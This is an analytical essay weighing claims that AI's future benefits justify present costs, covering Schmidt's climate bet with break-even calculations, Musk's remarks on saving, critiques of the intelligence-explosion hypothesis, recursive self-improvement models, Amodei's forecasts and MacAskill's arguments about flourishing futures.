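Financial interest matters more when investors don't bear the whole cost. O'Sullivan argues that private firms keep the gains if the breakthroughs arrive, but the public pays much of the bill for data centres and industrial policy if they don't. Suppose a project costs 100, of which investors pay 40 and the public 60, and success would earn the investors 300. The investors should go ahead if the chance of success is above 13%, but the project is worth its full cost only above 33%. Between those figures, rational investors would fund a project that is a bad bet for everyone else.

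The people in Boxtown did not choose to take part, just as humanity as a whole, in Häggström's complaint, has not consented to a launch. But the people in Boxtown are few enough that a company could ask for their consent or compensate them. A vague promise that everyone will benefit one day can make either step seem unnecessary.

### Schmidt's bet on the climate

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, made the best-known remark of this kind at an American think tank in October 2024. When the interviewer asked whether it was possible to meet both AI's energy needs and climate goals, Schmidt replied that people would miss the goals anyway because they were "not organized to do it". As ITPro's *'We're not going to hit the climate goals anyway'* reports, he added that he would "rather bet on AI solving the problem" than hold AI back and still have the problem. He had already mentioned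 better batteries and more efficient power lines, but thought AI's enormous needs would swamp those gains.

A month earlier, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had predicted in an essay "astounding triumphs" such as "fixing the climate" and establishing a space colony, according to an article in Project Syndicate. In the lines quoted there, Altman promises a benefit but does not claim that it excuses emissions now. Schmidt drew that conclusion when he preferred betting on AI to constraining it.

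His remark also relies on the claim that people will miss the climate goals whatever they do about AI. Even if they do, a small miss does less damage than a large one. It is also unclear how more intelligence would remove the obstacle if the obstacle is poor organisation. According to the Project Syndicate article, many of the technologies needed to stop adding carbon dioxide to the air already exist, but conflicting political and economic interests hold them back.

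In *Eric Schmidt's Risky Bet on AI and Climate Change*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that Schmidt was assuming AI would eventually be worth "essentially arbitrary environmental costs", and that nobody had made a tight argument for this. He thought the case for serious environmental harm was stronger than the case for the benefits, because the only reliable way companies knew to improve their systems was to make them larger and use more power. He added that Schmidt had a large stake in the companies building AI, and that society should have a vote on a bet of this size.

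Marcus also accused Schmidt of treating different kinds of AI as the same. Generative AI, which produces text, images and video, was using most of the power, but he expected smaller, specialised systems to do more for the climate. He quoted Thomas Dietterich, a pioneer of machine learning, making the same point.

Part of this reply is out of date. Marcus wrote before GPT-5 was released, and he supported his doubts by saying that generative AI couldn't reason reliably about river-crossing puzzles. That is a poor guide to what such systems can do two years later. His point about arbitrary costs doesn't depend on how capable the systems are. Neither does his question about which kind of AI would help, since a very capable chatbot still might not be the cheapest way to find a leaking gas pipe.

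### How likely would success have to be?

Schmidt gave no odds of success, but projections from the International Energy Agency (IEA) allow a rough estimate of what they would need to be. The bet breaks even when the expected cut in emissions equals the emissions AI adds. If AI adds *c* tonnes of carbon dioxide a year and its success would cut *b* tonnes a year, the break-even probability of success is *p* = *c*/*b*.

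Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, and the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026) projects about 950 TWh in 2030, around 3% of world demand. The IEA's *AI and climate change* (2025) estimates that data centres were responsible for about 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year when they used about 415 TWh. At that rate, the projected increase of 465 TWh would add about 200 million tonnes a year.

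The same 2025 analysis estimates that existing AI applications could cut emissions by 1,400 million tonnes in 2035 if organisations adopted them widely, for example to detect methane leaks in satellite data or to heat buildings and run factories with less energy. With these figures, *p* is 200/1,400, or about 14%. The bet would also break even if organisations were certain to achieve 14% of the possible savings.

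This assumes that the savings start immediately. Suppose instead that AI adds *c* tonnes in each of the next 25 years, but saves *b* tonnes a year only after a wait of *d* years. Then

*p* = (*c* × 25) / (*b* × (25 − *d*)).

Some warming damage is irreversible, which makes waiting worse. A cut in 2045 can offset an emission in 2027 when people add up the total, but it can't bring back a species that died out in the meantime. One way to represent this is to count each tonne emitted during the wait as *w* tonnes, which gives

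*p* = *c* × (*w* × *d* + 25 − *d*) / (*b* × (25 − *d*)).

The table shows the results with *b* at 1,400 million tonnes. The first column uses the 200 million tonnes added by growth to 2030. The second attributes to AI all the emissions the IEA now expects from data centres in 2035. The third uses a higher figure, for rapid AI adoption, from an article by IEA authors in the Italian energy journal RiEnergia. The second and third columns overstate AI's emissions, because data centres also do a great deal of other work.

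| Wait before savings begin | 200 million tonnes a year | 350 million tonnes a year | 500 million tonnes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 25% | 36% |
| 10 years | 24% | 42% | 60% |
| 10 years, early emissions count double | 33% | 58% | 83% |
| 15 years | 36% | 63% | 89% |
| 15 years, early emissions count double | 57% | 100% | never breaks even |
| 20 years | 71% | never breaks even | never breaks even |
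| 20 years, early emissions count double | never breaks even | never breaks even | never breaks even |

Counting early emissions double is only an illustration, since nobody knows exactly where the climate's tipping points are. Even without the doubling, the table shows that the bet is reasonable if the savings come soon and poor if they take twenty years. Someone who believes in the bet should therefore care a great deal about getting the existing applications into use.

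The use of AI to save energy is spreading slowly so far. The IEA wrote in 2025 that there was no momentum that could ensure widespread adoption, and that the total effect in 2035 might be marginal. Energy companies lack digital skills and usable data. People might also use up some of the savings, for example by switching from public transport to self-driving cars. In 2026 the IEA estimated that well-documented uses of AI could save about 3% of the energy the world consumes by 2035. It also estimated that faster economic growth due to AI could raise energy demand by 1–4%, which at the upper end would cancel the savings.

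The calculation also includes savings that people might achieve without the new data centres. If specialised systems running on today's computers could achieve three quarters of the 1,400 million tonnes, as Marcus's argument suggests they might, the extra emissions would be needed for only the remaining 350 million. The break-even probability with no wait would then rise from 14% to 57%.

Altman's phrase "fixing the climate" suggests a much larger benefit than better heating controls. The world emits about 35,000 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year by burning fuel. If superintelligence could end all of that, adding 200 million tonnes a year would break even at a probability of success of about 0.6% with no wait, or about 3% with a twenty-year wait. On these figures, even a fairly pessimistic person should accept the added emissions.

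The same sum shows how people could use the promise to justify almost anything. Someone who gave superintelligence a 50% chance of ending these emissions ten years from now could accept an extra 10,500 million tonnes every year until then and afterwards, nearly sixty times the IEA's 2025 estimate of what data centres were emitting. If the machine could also remove any amount of carbon dioxide from the air, there would be no limit to the extra emissions they could accept. The 50% estimate therefore needs very good evidence, and a general belief that superintelligence solves problems is not enough.

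*What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a draft philosophy chapter that discusses Schmidt and Altman, concludes that the risk is "simply unacceptable" because failure is much more likely than success and the attempt itself could end humanity's existence. Neither claim is convincing here. A bet can be much more likely to fail than to succeed and still be worth making at 0.6%, and emissions on the scale the IEA projects for data centres would make only a small difference to the climate. The chapter argues more convincingly that a machine that needed vast computing power and many years to find a solution would probably find it too late.

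### Musk on money and saving

In January 2026 Musk used the promise to dismiss a more personal worry, telling listeners of the *Moonshots* podcast not to worry about "squirreling money away for retirement" because in 10 or 20 years it wouldn't matter. Fortune (2026) pointed out that nearly all financial professionals advise the opposite. Musk did add that saving would be irrelevant only if any of what he and his hosts had predicted was true (The Singju Post, 2026).

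He was much less sure how this would work. He expected AI and robots to make goods so cheap that everyone would have a "universal high income", but when the hosts asked for details, he said he hadn't worked them all out. He predicted both social unrest and immense prosperity, and thought people live better as optimists who turn out wrong than as pessimists who turn out right.

That may help people's mood, but it is bad advice about pensions, because failing to save is a more serious mistake than saving unnecessarily. If a woman saves and abundance arrives, she will have missed some holidays, but if she doesn't save and it never arrives, she may be poor for the last twenty years of her life. If the second mistake is five times as bad as the first, she should keep saving unless she thinks the chance of abundance is above about 83%, and Musk offered nothing to justify such a figure.

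Musk gave an even closer example of what the critics describe in the same interview. He described a plan to launch a million tons of AI satellites into orbit each year, and one of the hosts, Peter Diamandis, asked whether there should be rules requiring owners to remove dead satellites. Musk answered that anyone able to launch so much could also start collecting the debris, then said he believed it would be "a solved problem given the amount of intelligence we're talking about". Others can examine the engineering claim about collecting debris, but the appeal to future intelligence would apply equally well to any other kind of damage.

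In July 2026 Musk went further and told The Economist that money itself would not matter within a decade. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked*, explains his reasoning that people want money to buy goods and services, so it loses its purpose once machines produce more of these than anyone can consume. The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* remarks that his decision to look on the bright side "conveniently serves his own interests". His companies are building both the AI systems and the robots.

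The investor Vinod Khosla, who also has a large stake in AI, replied that money would cease to matter "only if the politics permits this great abundance". He has warned that AI could let a small elite thrive while everyone else faces economic instability. This is a serious gap in Musk's reasoning, because the ability to produce enough for everyone does not determine how the output is distributed. If the machines' owners keep most of it, people without savings will be the worst off.

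The essayist Sam Kahn says Musk's prediction sounds like a preacher telling people to hand over their money now because the millennium is coming. The comparison is partly unfair, because Musk was not asking for donations and told The Economist he would be willing to pay "trillions in tax". But he does sell cars and AI services, and customers who stop saving have more to spend.

### A mistake or a strategy?

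Some critics think the promise is both a mistake in reasoning and useful to the people who make it. O'Sullivan says AI companies answer complaints about energy use by pointing to hypothetical benefits. He calls this a "temporal shell game" in which they "use the future to justify the present". He thinks frightening predictions work similarly. If AI might kill everyone, its makers can present themselves as the only people responsible enough to build it, and ordinary regulation of workplaces or surveillance looks trivial.

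O'Sullivan extends the objection to people who want caution. He grants that their abstract work clarified questions of control and long-term risk, but he thinks companies distort such ideas for commercial ends. His evidence that governments now favour distant dangers is mixed. He cites an American executive order of 2023 and the European Union's AI Act, but acknowledges that the order mentions civil rights and labour and that the Act tries to regulate present harms. Researchers can test by experiment whether talk of superintelligence draws attention away from other problems.

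In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the ideals behind the promise to twentieth-century eugenics. The acronym stands for seven overlapping movements that share these ideals, including transhumanism, singularitarianism and effective altruism. Gebru and Torres argue that developers use the language of safety and benefit to humanity to evade accountability for systems that harm marginalised groups. They also argue that engineers can't properly test a system that is supposed to do everything, whereas they can test one built for a stated task, such as reading X-rays.

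The engineering argument supports the objection more directly than the history does. People can claim that an undefined benefit is large enough to match any cost, whereas a developer who promises to cut a steelworks' energy use by 5% can turn out to be wrong. The movements' origins matter for other reasons, but a trade-off can be good even if the people who first proposed it had terrible motives.

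In *More Everything Forever* (2025), the science writer Adam Becker argues that technology billionaires believe in a kind of salvation through technology, and that this belief reduces complicated social problems to technical ones and makes the growth of their companies look like a moral duty. He thinks it lets them justify nearly anything they want to do. His account explains why the argument appeals to people with money and power, though many researchers who find it persuasive have little of either.

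Solnit calls the promise of later climate solutions a "glib excuse" because, she argues, people already have the solutions they need and only have to act on them. If she is right, betting on AI would help very little. Schmidt could agree that the solutions exist and still doubt that people will use them. They disagree about whether politics can improve without AI, and neither gives much evidence.

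### What defenders reply

Defenders point out that every choice has drawbacks, including waiting. Bostrom, for example, argues for haste by counting the deaths that an aligned superintelligence could prevent. Musk makes a similar argument about public debt. He told the *Moonshots* hosts that without AI and robots the United States would go bankrupt, so even someone who dislikes AI's risks has to compare them with that outcome.

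Pointing to the costs of delay is a good reply to anyone who counts only the costs of building AI. The critics can accept it, because they object to leaving costs out of the comparison. But defenders can exaggerate the costs of delay as easily as the benefits of AI. On Bostrom's assumptions, delaying superintelligence by a month would lead to about five million deaths, which would outweigh any plausible benefit to local people from pollution controls at one data centre. But the controls would cause that delay only if the whole transition waited for that data centre. Other companies would carry on, so the true delay might be a few hours or nothing. Musk's claim about bankruptcy similarly leaves out other ways a government can deal with debt, such as raising taxes.

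Defenders also say that AI's share of emissions is small. The IEA estimated in 2025 that data centres produced about 0.5% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions from burning fuel. It expects them to produce about 2% of emissions from electricity by 2035. The RiEnergia article concludes that fears of AI making climate change much worse appear overstated, as do hopes that AI alone will solve it.

This is largely right as an answer to the claim that AI will ruin the climate, but it doesn't support Schmidt's reasoning, because he accepted that AI's needs would be enormous and proposed to bet on AI anyway. Almost every industry can also say that its own share is small, and data centres are among the few whose emissions the IEA expects to rise up to 2030. A small global share also doesn't help people who live next to a gas turbine. Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of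 AI-based climate solutions* reports that companies are building AI infrastructure much faster than the energy sector is adopting AI to cut emissions.

People who put safety before speed also reply that their argument never required haste. By Bostrom's 2003 calculation, one percentage point of safety would justify a delay of 10 million years, so the calculation cannot excuse using dirty power to bring superintelligence a year closer. Some of the present harm does come from hurrying. The IEA reports that American developers are turning to on-site gas generators because connecting to the grid takes too long. A company willing to wait could avoid some of those emissions.

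However, the cautious argument can make other harms easy to dismiss. If a small gain in safety is worth millions of years of delay, then deaths from old age or hunger during the delay cannot change the answer, even if there were ten times as many. Bostrom's 2026 model is better here, because the best launch date depends on yearly mortality and the pace of safety research. But it leaves out emissions, lost wages and air pollution in Boxtown, so anyone using it to make a decision would have to account for those harms separately.

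## Would a safe superintelligence solve the other problems?

The case for putting a safe transition first assumes that an aligned superintelligence could solve most other problems or make them moot. This requires machines to become far more capable than people, and soon enough to help. It also requires that the other problems remain unsolved for lack of intelligence, and that the world would turn out well if people survived the transition. Someone could doubt any of these assumptions even if the superintelligence were perfectly safe.

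### How fast machines might improve machines

Good argued that machines able to design machines would start an intelligence explosion. The philosopher David Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, examines a more exact version from *Superintelligence*, a book that Bostrom published in 2014. It treats the speed of improvement as a fraction:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

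Optimisation power is the amount of skilled design effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to improve it by one unit. If doubling a machine's intelligence doubles the design work it does, and recalcitrance stays the same, intelligence grows by a constant percentage each year. Bostrom derived an intelligence explosion by also assuming that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises.

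Let *I* be both the machine's intelligence and its design effort, and let human designers contribute a constant effort of 1. If recalcitrance is proportional to 1/*I*, then

d*I*/d*t* = *k* × *I* × (1 + *I*).

Suppose people working alone would double the machine's intelligence every 18 months, and the machine starts by contributing as much as they do. Its intelligence then doubles in about 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months. These results closely match the figures Thorstad reports from the book. The same thousandfold growth would take twenty years if intelligence doubled every two years, and almost 350 years if it grew by 2% a year.

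Bostrom supported his assumption about recalcitrance with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. He supposed that computing systems had doubled in capacity about every 18 months while the effort put into them stayed roughly constant. Thorstad replies that the effort grew greatly. By one leading estimate, the research needed for each doubling rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, so progress was getting harder. He also denies that doubling the transistors on a chip doubles a machine's intelligence.

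Thorstad is also unpersuaded by Chalmers, who defended the proportionality thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. Chalmers suggested that a small difference in ability separated someone who could design a computer from someone who could design nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but designed no computers, so the example may concern a special talent for design rather than general intelligence.

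Very fast growth can also stop. In 1960 a model of world population, fitted to the accelerating growth of the time, predicted an infinite number of people by 2026. In the United Nations projection that Thorstad cites, the population levels off at around 11 billion by 2100.

### Harder ideas, bottlenecks and limits

Thorstad grants that machines may reach human-level intelligence, but disputes what is supposed to happen next. He compares research to fishing in a deep pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first and the rest are deeper and warier. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, but by the 2000s the figure was less than one. He thinks AI researchers would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problems rather than from who works on them.

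Under Moore's law, engineers doubled the number of transistors on a chip about 21 or 22 times between 1971 and 2014. If the research needed for each doubling rose eighteenfold over that time, each doubling took about 14% more work than the one before. If AI systems did the research, progress would speed up as long as each doubling of computing power raised the amount of useful research they could do by more than 14%, even though ideas kept getting harder to find. With a smaller gain, progress would slow down. Twice as many chips can run twice as many copies of an AI researcher, which seems more than enough, unless the extra copies have to wait for something.

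Riley Harris summarised Thorstad's paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, where one commenter made a similar point about economic growth. The commenter said that standard models predict accelerating growth despite strongly diminishing returns to research, provided that AI can do most economically useful tasks and that extra output can pay for more AI workers. A defender of the paper replied that it never treated diminishing returns as decisive, only as one of several reasons to demand strong evidence. The defender thought proponents had not supplied that evidence.

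The thing the extra copies wait for is a bottleneck. If engineers can speed up nine tenths of a process but not the last tenth, the whole can never run more than ten times faster. In general, if a fraction *f* of the work becomes *s* times faster, the overall gain is

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*).

When *f* is 0.9, a speed-up of 100 times gives an overall gain of about 9 times, and a speed-up of 1,000 times gives 9.9 times. Thorstad's examples of work that may be hard to speed up include mining key materials, generating energy and building factories.

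One commenter on the summary thinks this argument proves too much, because an intelligent search finds ways around bottlenecks, and bottlenecks did not prevent superhuman chess programs. A second commenter argues that the inputs to AI progress can stand in for one another. If data run short, for example, developers can look for algorithms that need less data or use more computing power to generate new data. This is a good reply where one input can replace another, as data and computing power sometimes can, but it is weaker for a chip factory that takes years to build. Even if a tenth of the research could never be sped up, though, a century of research could be done in ten years, which is slower than Bostrom's 18 months but still an enormous change.

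Physical limits also raise the question of how intelligent machines could become. The best transistors Thorstad describes are only about ten times as wide as an atom, more current would overheat the chips, and a new semiconductor plant costs billions. These limits are real, but he gives no reason to think they would stop machines near human intelligence. The commenter who mentioned chess also argued that people must be near the bottom of the range of creatures able to design something smarter than themselves. If so, machines could become much more intelligent than people, but we can't infer from this how quickly they would do so.

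Thorstad's last objection is that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which found that exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. Transistor counts rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but hardly anyone would call today's computers 33 million times more intelligent than those of 1972.

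The chess and Go results depend on the scale used to measure improvement. Under the standard Elo rating formula, a gain of 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a fixed opponent by ten, so a program that gains 400 points every decade improves linearly in rating and exponentially in its odds of winning. Intelligence has no natural unit that would settle which description is right. Thorstad invites proponents to supply a measure that shows consistent exponential growth, which is fair, since they are the ones predicting an explosion. But he wrote in 2022, before today's leading systems existed, and results from board games and oil reservoirs are a poor guide to systems that can write software and help with research.

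### Is the feedback already self-sustaining?

AI plainly helps to build AI, and two papers from September 2026 examine how much of each gain returns as a further gain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models AI progress as a set of feedback loops. The strength of a loop depends on the product of its elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%.

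Suppose that a 1% gain in AI capability raises the output of AI research by 0.6%, and that a 1% rise in research output raises capability by 0.7%. A 1% gain in capability then leads to a second gain of 0.42%, a third of 0.18%, and so on, for a total of about 1.7%. If better systems also earn money that pays for more chips, and this second loop returns another 0.3%, each 1% gain returns 0.72% and the total rises to about 3.6%. Several loops that are each too weak to sustain an explosion can therefore come close to one together, and if their combined return passes 1%, each gain is larger than the last.

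A back-of-the-envelope calculation by Cunningham and colleagues suggests that today's loops are not yet strong enough for a self-sustaining acceleration, but that they appear to be getting stronger. The calculation could easily be wrong by enough to matter, because near the threshold a small error can change whether gains are predicted to fade or grow. The result still fits Thorstad's view of the present better than Bostrom's model, in which the explosion would be under way soon after machines did half the design work.

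*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the strength of the feedback with how quickly further progress gets harder. It defines a reproduction number, similar to the one epidemiologists use for a disease. Small improvements grow from one development cycle to the next if this number is above 1 and die away if it is below 1. The number would be one half in the fading sequence Chalmers described, where a 10% gain led to 5% and then 2.5%.

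This threshold is hard to see from outside. If the reproduction number were 1.1, an extra 1% improvement would grow to only about 2.6% after ten cycles, which developers could mistake for ordinary progress. After fifty cycles, it would grow more than a hundredfold. The paper also notes that progress can be rapid without any self-amplification, for example because companies are spending more. So neither a run of impressive new models nor a quiet year is enough to establish whether an explosion has begun. Better evidence would come from measuring the loop itself, including how much of each improvement carries over into the next system and how long a development cycle takes.

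Cunningham and colleagues add that even if the explosion comes, AI systems might get much better at the benchmarks used in AI research without getting much better at the broader range of useful work. Systems that were excellent at improving AI would then be little help to a hospital. Solving other problems would require the broader kind of progress. It would not strictly require an explosion, since machines that became far more able than people over thirty years could also cure diseases, although many people now alive would miss the benefit.

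### Amodei's compressed century

Dario Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* makes one of the most detailed cases that such machines would do a great deal of good. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, an AI company, and admits that people in his position can sound like propagandists when they praise AI. He imagines an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can work alone on tasks that take days or weeks. Its owners can run millions of copies, each at 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

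Amodei rejects the idea that such a system would transform the world within days, because intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust". He also rejects the idea that it would add very little. Economists ask how much an extra worker or machine adds to production when everything else stays the same, and he proposes asking the same about extra intelligence. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains little from more pilots. He lists five things that could run short in the same way.

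| Limiting factor | Amodei's example |
|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at a fixed pace, and many experiments have to follow one another |
| Need for data | Physicists have plenty of theories of particles, but too few accelerator results to choose between them |
| Intrinsic complexity | Nobody can predict a chaotic system much further ahead, however clever they are |
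| Constraints from humans | Laws, habits and fears have held back nuclear power and supersonic flight |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light |

Even with these limits, Amodei predicts that AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years (quoted in the blog post *Dario Amodei on powerful AI*, 2024). He argues that very few discoveries, perhaps one major one a year, drive more than half of all progress in biology. Examples include genome sequencing and CRISPR, a method for editing genes. He thinks a large supply of brilliant researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast as now.

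He has some evidence that talent is what limits these discoveries. The same few scientists often make several of them, and many successful projects had little money. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes in general. Hindsight makes this example look simpler than it was. In any year biologists know thousands of odd facts about bacteria, and most of them lead nowhere. A superintelligence might pick out the useful ones by reasoning alone, or it might have to test hundreds of candidates in the laboratory and wait for the bacteria to grow. Scientists who have made one great discovery also get better laboratories and assistants, which could partly explain why they make another.

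Faster thinking alone would not bring the predicted speed. If a new drug takes twelve years, with four spent on ideas and design and eight on experiments and clinical trials, an AI that did the thinking a hundred times faster would cut the total to about eight years. If the AI also supplied ten times as many good candidates, and there were enough laboratories and volunteers to test them, ten times as many drugs would arrive each year, but the first would still take about eight years. Amodei thinks that scientists could pursue many of the discoveries in parallel, and that AI would gradually find ways around the limits, for example by replacing tests on animals with tests on cells, or by improving the system of trials.

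Amodei expects AI to keep getting smarter quickly, but with less effect than people might imagine, because factors other than intelligence will eventually hold it back. Some readers think he gives these limits too much weight. In *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a LessWrong discussion, a commenter asked how anyone could be confident that there was no way to speed up or circumvent them. Nobody can be confident of that for every bottleneck, but a claim that AI might remove a particular one needs its own argument, not just a general appeal to greater intelligence. For example, a particle accelerator takes years to build because people have to dig a tunnel, and a better design might shorten that work by half or by nine tenths.

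Mathematics has the fewest of these limits. A proof needs no cells, accelerator or volunteers, and if a machine writes it in a formal language, a computer can check it. Software comes next, since programmers can test most code immediately, but a finished product also needs someone to decide what users want, find faults and persuade people to adopt it. If writing code is 30% of the work of releasing a product, an AI that triples coding speed raises releases by only 25%. Rapid success in mathematics or programming is therefore weak evidence of how quickly a machine would cure dementia, even though it is good evidence of the machine's capability.

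### Problems that persist because people disagree

*What Good is Superintelligent AI?* is much more skeptical. Tanya de Villiers-Botha, a senior lecturer in philosophy at Stellenbosch University, published it in November 2025 as a chapter of *Computers with Salaries and Cemeteries*, a book on the ethics of AI.

De Villiers-Botha denies that intelligence is a single scale on which a machine could rank above people. Bats, caterpillars and chimpanzees have different abilities, suited to their ways of life. More of one ability need not bring more of another, so a machine that uses language fluently may still lack social skill or scientific creativity. A machine that was best at everything would avoid this difficulty, but she thinks nobody knows how to build one. A useful system would be more limited, able to tell relevant information from irrelevant information and work on human timescales. But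 in limiting it, the designers might accidentally remove its ability to find the solution they wanted.

Some of her evidence is dated. She bases her claim that AI systems have surprising gaps in their abilities on studies from before 2025, and such gaps can close quickly. Her more general point still holds, because people still have to find out separately whether a system that excels at one task can do another. Amodei assumes this question is already settled, since he defines his AI as better than a Nobel laureate at nearly everything.

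Her argument about coordination doesn't depend on what machines can do. She quotes Kurzweil's forecast that pollution will stop and that hunger and poverty "will be solved". She argues that these problems seem intractable partly because many people and governments who follow their own short-term interests would have to act differently. A solution, she says, must work, arrive in time, and be morally acceptable to everyone. The last condition is too strict, since no tax or treaty has ever met it, but a solution does need the consent of those who could block it.

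Two countries that share a lake illustrate when intelligence would help. Cleaning up its own factories would cost either country 10 and benefit each country by 6. If both clean up, each pays 10 and gains 12, so both are better off by 2. If only one does, it loses 4. Both governments already understand this, so a superintelligent adviser who explained it again would change nothing. Now suppose the adviser invents a filter that lowers the cost to 5. Each country then gains 1 by cleaning up its own factories, whatever the other does, so neither has to trust the other.

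Superintelligence would therefore help most with political problems that it could turn into technical ones. Inventing cheap clean energy, for example, might settle much of the dispute over climate change. Superintelligence could also help with trust, for example by designing a way to verify that each side is keeping a treaty. It would help much less when two peoples claim the same holy city, because no invention can give both sole possession.

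A machine with enough power could impose a settlement. But Amodei points out that an aligned AI would not want to break laws or harm people to get results, so human constraints bind a safe machine more tightly than an unsafe one. The safer the superintelligence is in this sense, the more it has to wait for people to agree. De Villiers-Botha adds that a machine able to solve problems people cannot would need freedom to choose its own goals, and might choose goals that were bad for people. If she is right, a machine may not be able to both be safe and solve everything. But solving such problems may not require that freedom. A research assistant can choose which experiments to run without choosing whether to work on cancer.

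### Surviving the transition is not enough

Suppose that the superintelligence is safe, medicine advances by a century in ten years and everyone becomes rich. In *Better Futures*, a series of essays for the research organisation Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) argues that such a future could still fall far short of what was possible. He distinguishes Surviving, the probability that humanity avoids a near-total loss of value this century, from Flourishing, the expected value of the future if it does. He measures value on a scale where extinction is 0% and the best futures that people could realistically achieve are 100%.

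Let *S* be Surviving and *F* be Flourishing, so that the expected value of the future is *S* × *F*. Making survival certain would add (1 − *S*) × *F*. Making the future as good as possible for those who survive would add *S* × (1 − *F*). The first row below is close to MacAskill's views. The last row shows the view of someone who expects survivors to get nearly everything right.

| Surviving | Flourishing | Gain from certain survival | Gain from the best future | Second gain divided by the first |
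|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 2% | 72% | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.25% | 90.25% | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.01% | 98.01% | 9,801 |
| 80% | 90% | 18% | 8% | 0.44 |

The comparison shows how much there is to gain but leaves out how hard it would be to achieve. MacAskill thinks improving the future may be harder than preventing extinction, so he claims only that the two deserve roughly similar priority. The ranking also depends almost entirely on *F*, so the main question is why anyone should think *F* is as low as 10%.

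Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay in the series by Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill, responds by describing what it calls a common-sense utopia, in which a hundred billion people live happily at any one time, free to do almost anything that harms nobody else. War has ended, nature has recovered and animals hardly suffer. The essay then describes mistakes that the inhabitants might not notice. They might own conscious digital minds as people now own software, or give such minds the vote and lose control of society to them. They might fill the world with blissful beings who have no friends and learn nothing, or reject bliss when it was the only thing worth having. The first people to reach other star systems might claim them permanently. Many of these questions have no safe answer that every reasonable moral view would accept.

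History gives some support to this worry. Most people since the invention of farming have lived in societies with slavery, the subjugation of women or other great wrongs, which often even the victims did not see as wrong. Moorhouse and MacAskill think today's treatment of farm animals, with tens of billions living in misery each year, may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing.

To explain how one mistake could do so much damage, they treat a world's value as the product of several factors, for example its scores between 0 and 1 for wealth, freedom, peace, health and treatment of digital minds.

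| World | Scores | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very good at everything | 0.9 on all five | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| Excellent, with one terrible flaw | 0.95 on four, 0.05 on digital minds | 0.77 | 0.04 |
| Mediocre at everything | 0.6 on all five | 0.60 | 0.08 |

The world that mistreats digital minds is clearly better than the mediocre one if value is an average, but only about half as good if value is a product. Multiplying the scores means that even the world that scores 0.9 on everything loses about two fifths of the possible value. Moorhouse and MacAskill also consider worlds whose scores are random and independent. With five factors, the expected value is about 0.03, three in four worlds are worth less than 0.034, and only about one in a thousand is worth more than 0.48.

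These results depend on two assumptions that a critic could reject. One is that the factors multiply. The essay compares this to someone whose life is going well in every respect except for chronic pain or severe depression, and suggests that such a life may be closer to the median than to the best. That is plausible for severe depression, which makes it hard to enjoy anything else. It is less plausible that a rich and peaceful world would be worth almost nothing to the people in it because digital minds elsewhere were treated badly, however serious that wrong was.

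The other assumption is that the five scores are independent, but a society wise enough to deal fairly with digital minds would probably make better decisions about war and freedom too. In the extreme case where all five scores are always equal, the expected value rises from 0.03 to about 0.17. People also don't choose their future at random. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) warns against concluding that great futures are very unlikely, since hardly any way of shaping metal makes an aircraft, yet aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them. A safe superintelligence might help people aim for a great future by pointing out inconsistencies in their moral views or consequences they had missed. But engineers can see when an aircraft fails to fly, and people may have no comparable test for a mistaken idea of what makes life worthwhile.

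Proponents of the dominance claim can object that this standard is absurdly high. According to a post in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best one need not be barren or hollow. Even the present world without its harm and pain might be worth only a tiny fraction of a great future. Most people would accept the common-sense utopia at once if offered it, and would regard nearly all their problems as solved.

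This reply works for people who judge the future by comparing it with the present. It is a problem for anyone who ranks a safe transition first because of the astronomical number of lives at stake. If the common-sense utopia had a hundred billion people at a time for a billion years, and each lived for a century, it would contain 10¹⁸ lives, or one part in 10³⁴ of Bostrom's larger estimate of 10⁵². Measured by the number of lives, it would lose almost all the possible value. Someone who considers it nearly perfect must think that lives beyond that number add little value, in which case the number of possible lives no longer makes the stakes vast.

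### Which problems the premise fits

The premise that a safe superintelligence would solve the other problems is most convincing for problems where people mainly lack ideas and can check an answer quickly. It becomes less convincing the more a solution depends on waiting, building or persuading people.

| Problem | What holds back a solution now | What a safe superintelligence could add |
|---|---|---|
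| Open questions in mathematics | Ideas | Answers that a computer can check |
| Cancer and dementia | Ideas, data and slow trials | Many more treatments, though patients may wait years for them |
| Ageing | The same, plus decades of follow-up | Possibly a cure, with proof long after the first use |
| Climate change | Construction, cost and politics | Cheaper technology, which people still have to build |
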